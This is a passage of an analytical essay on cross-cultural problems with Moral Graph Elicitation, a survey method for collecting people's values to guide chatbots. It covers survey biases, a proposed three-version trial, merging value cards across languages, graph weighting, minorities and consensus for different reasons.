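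American answers aren't a neutral baseline either. *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (Replication Index, 2020) reports that halo bias, a general tendency to see oneself favourably, strongly influenced Americans' ratings of their own personalities in a comparison with Japan. A team therefore shouldn't adjust other countries' approval rates to match those from the American trial.

The American figures are also hard to interpret because Klingefjord and colleagues describe the 89% result in three ways: participants thought their own value's position was fair, they endorsed the winner ahead of their own value, or, in the abstract, they thought the final graph was fair. These are different opinions, since a woman could accept her own value's position, consider the graph as a whole unfair to her church, and still think her value wiser than the winner. The version about endorsing the winner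 also leaves out everyone whose value won, so it describes a smaller group. A team should ask the three questions separately and publish their exact wording.

The comparison with Polis, in which MGE scored higher, is better evidence because Americans answered both surveys and presumably had similar habits of answering. A team could repeat the comparison in each country.

### The people participants compare themselves with

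A man who is 5 feet 9 inches tall may call himself tall in one country and short in another. Heine, Lehman and colleagues call this the reference-group effect in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (2002), and argue that it also distorts ratings of values. They collected 76 earlier comparisons of individualism and collectivism between East Asians and North Americans, of which only 42 went in the expected direction, about as many as chance would produce.

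They then questioned 27 Canadians who had taught in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada, all of whom knew both cultures. When participants weren't told whom to compare themselves with, the groups showed only weak signs of the expected pattern. When they compared themselves with people from the other country, the Canadians were clearly more independent and the Japanese clearly more interdependent. When they compared themselves with their compatriots, the Canadians rated themselves as more interdependent than the Japanese did.

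A preprint, *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?*, disputes how serious the effect is. In three large international datasets, people in richer countries rated their own social and economic status higher. This pattern wouldn't appear if people compared themselves only with their neighbours, so it is good evidence that many ratings remain informative despite the effect. But most people have some idea of how rich their country is, while hardly anyone in Kano has seen a values card from Ohio. Someone who has only filled in official forms may be impressed by any interviewer who listens, while someone who has had therapy may expect more.

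### Tests that rely less on approval

A participant could try to pick her own card from a set of four. The other three should come from people who chose the same scenario and started from a similar position, and an editor should reword all four so that she can't recognise her card by its phrasing. Guesses would be right 25% of the time, so if 70% of participants choose correctly, about 60% recognised their card and 10% guessed correctly (a quarter of the remaining 40%). Harzing found that ranking answers removes the biases of rating scales, and choosing among cards should have a similar advantage.

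The test depends on well-chosen decoys. For the eldest son who moved home, one decoy should list the same acts of care but leave out his duty as the eldest. If people like him often choose this decoy, either the duty matters less to them than the team thought, or their own cards express it badly.

Relatives can take the same test, since they have seen the participant make real choices. However, a mother may choose the card that describes what a good daughter ought to care about. Relatives also share the participant's standards of comparison. *What do cross-national comparisons of personality traits tell us?* found that countries' average conscientiousness scores didn't correlate strongly with the behaviour and demographic facts that should predict conscientiousness, whether people rated themselves or their peers. Relatives should therefore choose between cards rather than rate one, and describe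 an occasion that explains their choice. The participant must agree beforehand, and the team shouldn't use this test for subjects such as abortion.

A second interview about six weeks later can show whether the participant arrives at much the same card. This would catch some values she made up to be helpful. But a chatbot that misleads her the same way twice will also get the same card twice, so the second interview should use a different model and a different opening question. A changed card isn't always a failure, because MGE assumes people's values can improve. The team can show her both cards and ask whether she changed her mind or one card was wrong from the start.

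Predicting later judgments is a harder test. Each participant sees ten new questions addressed to a chatbot, each with two possible replies, and chooses the better reply. A local reader predicts her choices from her card alone. A second reader predicts them from only her age, sex, religion and schooling, and a third from only her opening answer. If the first reader gets 70% right and the others get 68%, the interview has added almost nothing. Some of the questions should set a duty against a personal preference, because a card is most likely to mislead there.

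If the team still wants ratings, it can calibrate them with *anchoring vignettes*, fixed cases that everyone rates. Gary King and colleagues (2004) used them to compare how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. Chinese respondents rated their own say higher, but they also applied lower standards when rating invented people who had hardly any say. Once the researchers adjusted for this difference, Mexico ranked higher.

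For MGE, participants could read three short interviews, each with a card, and rate how well each card represents the person interviewed. These ratings are invented:

| Participant | Card that misses the point | Partly accurate card | Accurate card | Her own card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Ohio | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| In Kano | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Both women give their own card a 4. The woman in Ohio rates hers above the partly accurate card, while the woman in Kano rates the two equally. This calibration works only if people in both places agree about how good the example cards are. The eldest son's card would be a poor example, because people may disagree about whether leaving out his birth order matters. A card on a subject unrelated to the interview would be safer.

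### A trial that could settle the dispute

Defenders and critics of MGE could agree on a trial that distinguishes three claims: that the format is neutral, that only the interview's wording is biased, and that the definition itself is biased. Comparing the original with one fully adapted version couldn't separate the last two, because the adaptation would change both the questions and the card. The trial therefore needs three versions:

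- the original questions and card
- new questions with the original card
- new questions with a new card, which adds the three optional fields (owed to, authority, binds others)

The new fields go beyond the definition, which describes only what one person attends to. The team should run all three versions on the same current model, or it could mistake a better model for a better method.

Ohio, Kano and Osaka would be reasonable places for the test, since Nigeria and Japan differ greatly from each other and from the United States. In each place, software should assign participants to the three versions at random. Heine and colleagues recommend comparing conditions within each culture because people in all the conditions then share the same standards and habits of answering. For example, they note that if Iyengar and Lepper's experiment had included only children whose mothers chose the task,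 the Asian American children might have worked harder just because they liked the task more.

Each participant should answer the scenario in her own words before learning anything about the versions. Local readers who don't know which version each person received can later pick out the answers that begin with a duty or a command. Since participants answer before they are assigned a version, the version can't affect who belongs to this group.

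The main measure should be how well a reader can predict participants' later choices from their cards. A richer card makes it easier for participants to recognise their own, but it helps a reader predict their choices only if the extra information is accurate. For participants who began with a duty or command, the three claims might predict these shares of correct answers:

| Claim | Original version | New questions, original card | New questions, new card |
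|---|---|---|---|
| The format is neutral | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Only the wording is biased | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| The definition itself is biased | 60% | 60% | 70% |

The exact figures are invented, and both sides should replace them with their own before the trial. The pattern in Ohio matters as much as that elsewhere, because the original version may be biased against duties everywhere. If the new card does no better than the original, but a local interviewer's unrestricted notes allow much better predictions, the problem may be the idea of describing values as things a person attends to.

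The trial would need about 450 people who begin with a duty, roughly 50 for each version in each place, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. This assumes individual scores have a standard deviation of about 18 points. If a third of participants begin with a duty, the team would need about 1,350 interviews.

Three equal results would not clearly support neutrality if the new questions were badly written. Both sides should therefore approve the questions after a pilot and state in advance what result would change their minds.

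### Merging cards across languages

The team has to decide which cards express the same value before it can combine votes from two countries. The American trial started with no stored cards. When a participant's card matched one that had since been stored, the participant saw only the stored version.

The earliest participants therefore have the most influence on the wording. If the team starts in Ohio, a woman in Kano might see only a translated Ohio card, with no version of her own to compare it with. She might approve it out of courtesy. The team would do better to build a separate collection in each language, let participants approve their own cards, and look for matches afterwards.

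If the software translates a Hausa card into English before comparing it with others, the translation may remove an important difference. To check, the team can ask bilingual people to write some pairs of cards that express the same value in both languages, and other pairs that differ in one important respect. The software should match the cards in the first kind of pair and keep those in the second apart.

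When the team doubts that two cards match, it can look for a case in which they would lead to different advice. For the Ohio and Kano cards about finding wise mentors, the team could ask the people who hold them what a chatbot should do if the elder says no and the girl still wants to go ahead. If people in Ohio want it to help her decide for herself, and people in Kano want it to send her back to the elder, the cards express different values.

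If doubt remains, the team should link the cards without merging them. It can merge them later, but it can't tell which of two meanings people had in mind when they voted on a merged card.

### One graph, separate graphs or both

Suppose that 400 people in population A and 100 in population B vote on the same transition story. In A, 70% say that the person became wiser, and in B, 25% do. If the team pools the votes, support is

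$$\frac{400 \times 0.70 + 100 \times 0.25}{500} = 0.61$$

and the majority rule creates an arrow. If the team gives the two populations equal weight, support is 47.5% and there is no arrow. The arrow appears whenever A has more than about 56% of the weight, so the result may depend on where it was easier to recruit. Weighting by the number of inhabitants is also a political choice. If B had three times as many inhabitants as A, support would fall to about 36%.

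Here is the same story with two others, again with invented percentages:

| Story | Yes in A | Yes in B | Pooled votes | Equal weights | Majority in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 25% | 61% | 47.5% | A only |
| Second | 80% | 65% | 77% | 72.5% | Both |
| Third | 45% | 90% | 54% | 67.5% | B only |

A pooled graph would contain all three arrows, although the two populations agree on only one. PageRank could make this worse, because it passes support along the arrows. Suppose people in B judge a second value wiser than their first, but only people in A judge a third wiser than the second. In the pooled graph, B's votes for the second value would also raise the third value's score, even though B rejected it.

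Separate graphs avoid this, but each has fewer votes, and somebody has to decide which graph applies to which user. The daughter in Ohio whose parents live in Kano could reasonably belong to either. Two populations may also approve opposite arrows, which would form a cycle in a combined graph. Klingefjord and colleagues left out the arrows in the one small cycle they found. For irreconcilable conflicts, they suggest training separate models or using another method, such as voting. Leaving out every cycle between countries would delete some of the disagreements a team most needs to know about.

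A third possibility is a shared graph with local branches. An arrow enters the shared part only if a majority in each population approves it. Otherwise, it stays in the branch of any population whose majority approves it. As with contexts, a branch should apply because of what a user believes or asks for, not because of her nationality. This option seems the best of the three because it keeps real agreement without hiding disagreement.

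But it needs many more votes than the American trial had. Suppose 60% of people in every population would approve an arrow. A sample of 15 votes from one population would show a majority only about 79% of the time. The arrow would therefore reach the shared part about 62% of the time with two populations, and about 9% of the time with ten. With 100 votes from each of the ten, the chance rises to about three quarters. A team with few votes could mistake sampling noise for cultural disagreement.

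Klingefjord and colleagues might object that the rule resembles "bridging", which favours whatever the most diverse people agree on. They reject bridging because it cuts off moral learning, and new insights often begin with a few people. In 1700, an arrow towards treating slavery as wrong would have failed in most countries. Local branches partly answer this objection, because an insight from one population stays in the graph, where people elsewhere can read the story and vote on it again later.

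### Minorities within each population

Counting each population separately protects B from A, but it doesn't protect minorities within B. Suppose that 80 of B's 100 voters belong to its main religion and 20 to another. If 10% of the first group and 85% of the second approve the arrow, 8 and 17 voters approve it, the same 25% of B as before. On this question, B's minority agrees with most people in A. A chatbot that used B's branch for everyone in B would give members of the minority advice that most of them reject.

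The team should therefore report votes by religion, sex, region and schooling wherever it has enough people. Twenty votes are too few for a firm conclusion, so the team may need to recruit more people from small groups and then reduce their weight in the total. It could also keep an arrow out of the shared part if a large majority of any sizeable group rejects it. This would give groups a veto, and somebody would have to decide which groups count. Leaving this undecided would still favour some groups, because it would treat national borders as the only divisions that matter.

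Publishing these results can be dangerous. If the minority consists of people who have left the main religion, a table of their opinions in one town could help others identify them. The team may have to combine data from several towns or withhold some results.

### Agreement for different reasons

Populations may approve the same arrow for different reasons. Charles Taylor argues in "Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights" (1999) that such agreement can be enough. He hopes that people with different religions and philosophies can agree on norms of conduct while disagreeing about why the norms are right. One of his examples is reformist Buddhists in Thailand, who support democracy and human rights because they believe in non-violence and in each person's responsibility for their own enlightenment. They don't need a Western theory of individual rights to do so.

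In the same way, the eldest son and the Ohio woman who moved home could agree that a chatbot should help carers notice changes in a parent's walking. He cares for his parents because he thinks he owes it to them as the eldest, and she cares for hers because she wants to spend their last years with them. The shared graph could include what they both attend to, while their reasons stay on their own cards.

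Taylor is writing about norms, however, and MGE collects values. Two people can accept the same chatbot reply while attending to different things, and by MGE's definition they then hold different values. A team that wants this kind of consensus should therefore look for agreement about replies as well as cards, for example by showing the same replies to people in both populations and asking which ones they could accept.

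Critics can object that reasons matter as soon as a new case comes up. If the parents say they no longer want help, the Ohio woman may feel free to leave, while the son may think his duty continues. Taylor accepts that an agreement is fragile if people don't come to understand one another's reasons. A team can look for weak points by testing replies to new questions, but it can't foresee every case.

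Another objection is that the easiest agreements to reach are often too vague to be useful. For example, the public exercise in writing principles produced the statement "The AI should always do the right thing". Requiring people to agree on particular replies makes such vague agreements less likely.

It is also hard to know whether a consensus is unforced. If women in Kano vote as their husbands expect, or participants in China repeat an official slogan out of fear, their agreement with participants in Ohio is not the kind Taylor has in mind. Private interviews and separate results for women would help, but they can't rule out pressure.

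Finally, some people's reasons don't allow them to accept the shared norm. The Christian participant in the American trial, for example, refused to support a chatbot that encourages people in other faiths. A developer may still decide to build one, but shouldn't count her as part of the consensus, even if she would tolerate it for the sake of peace.
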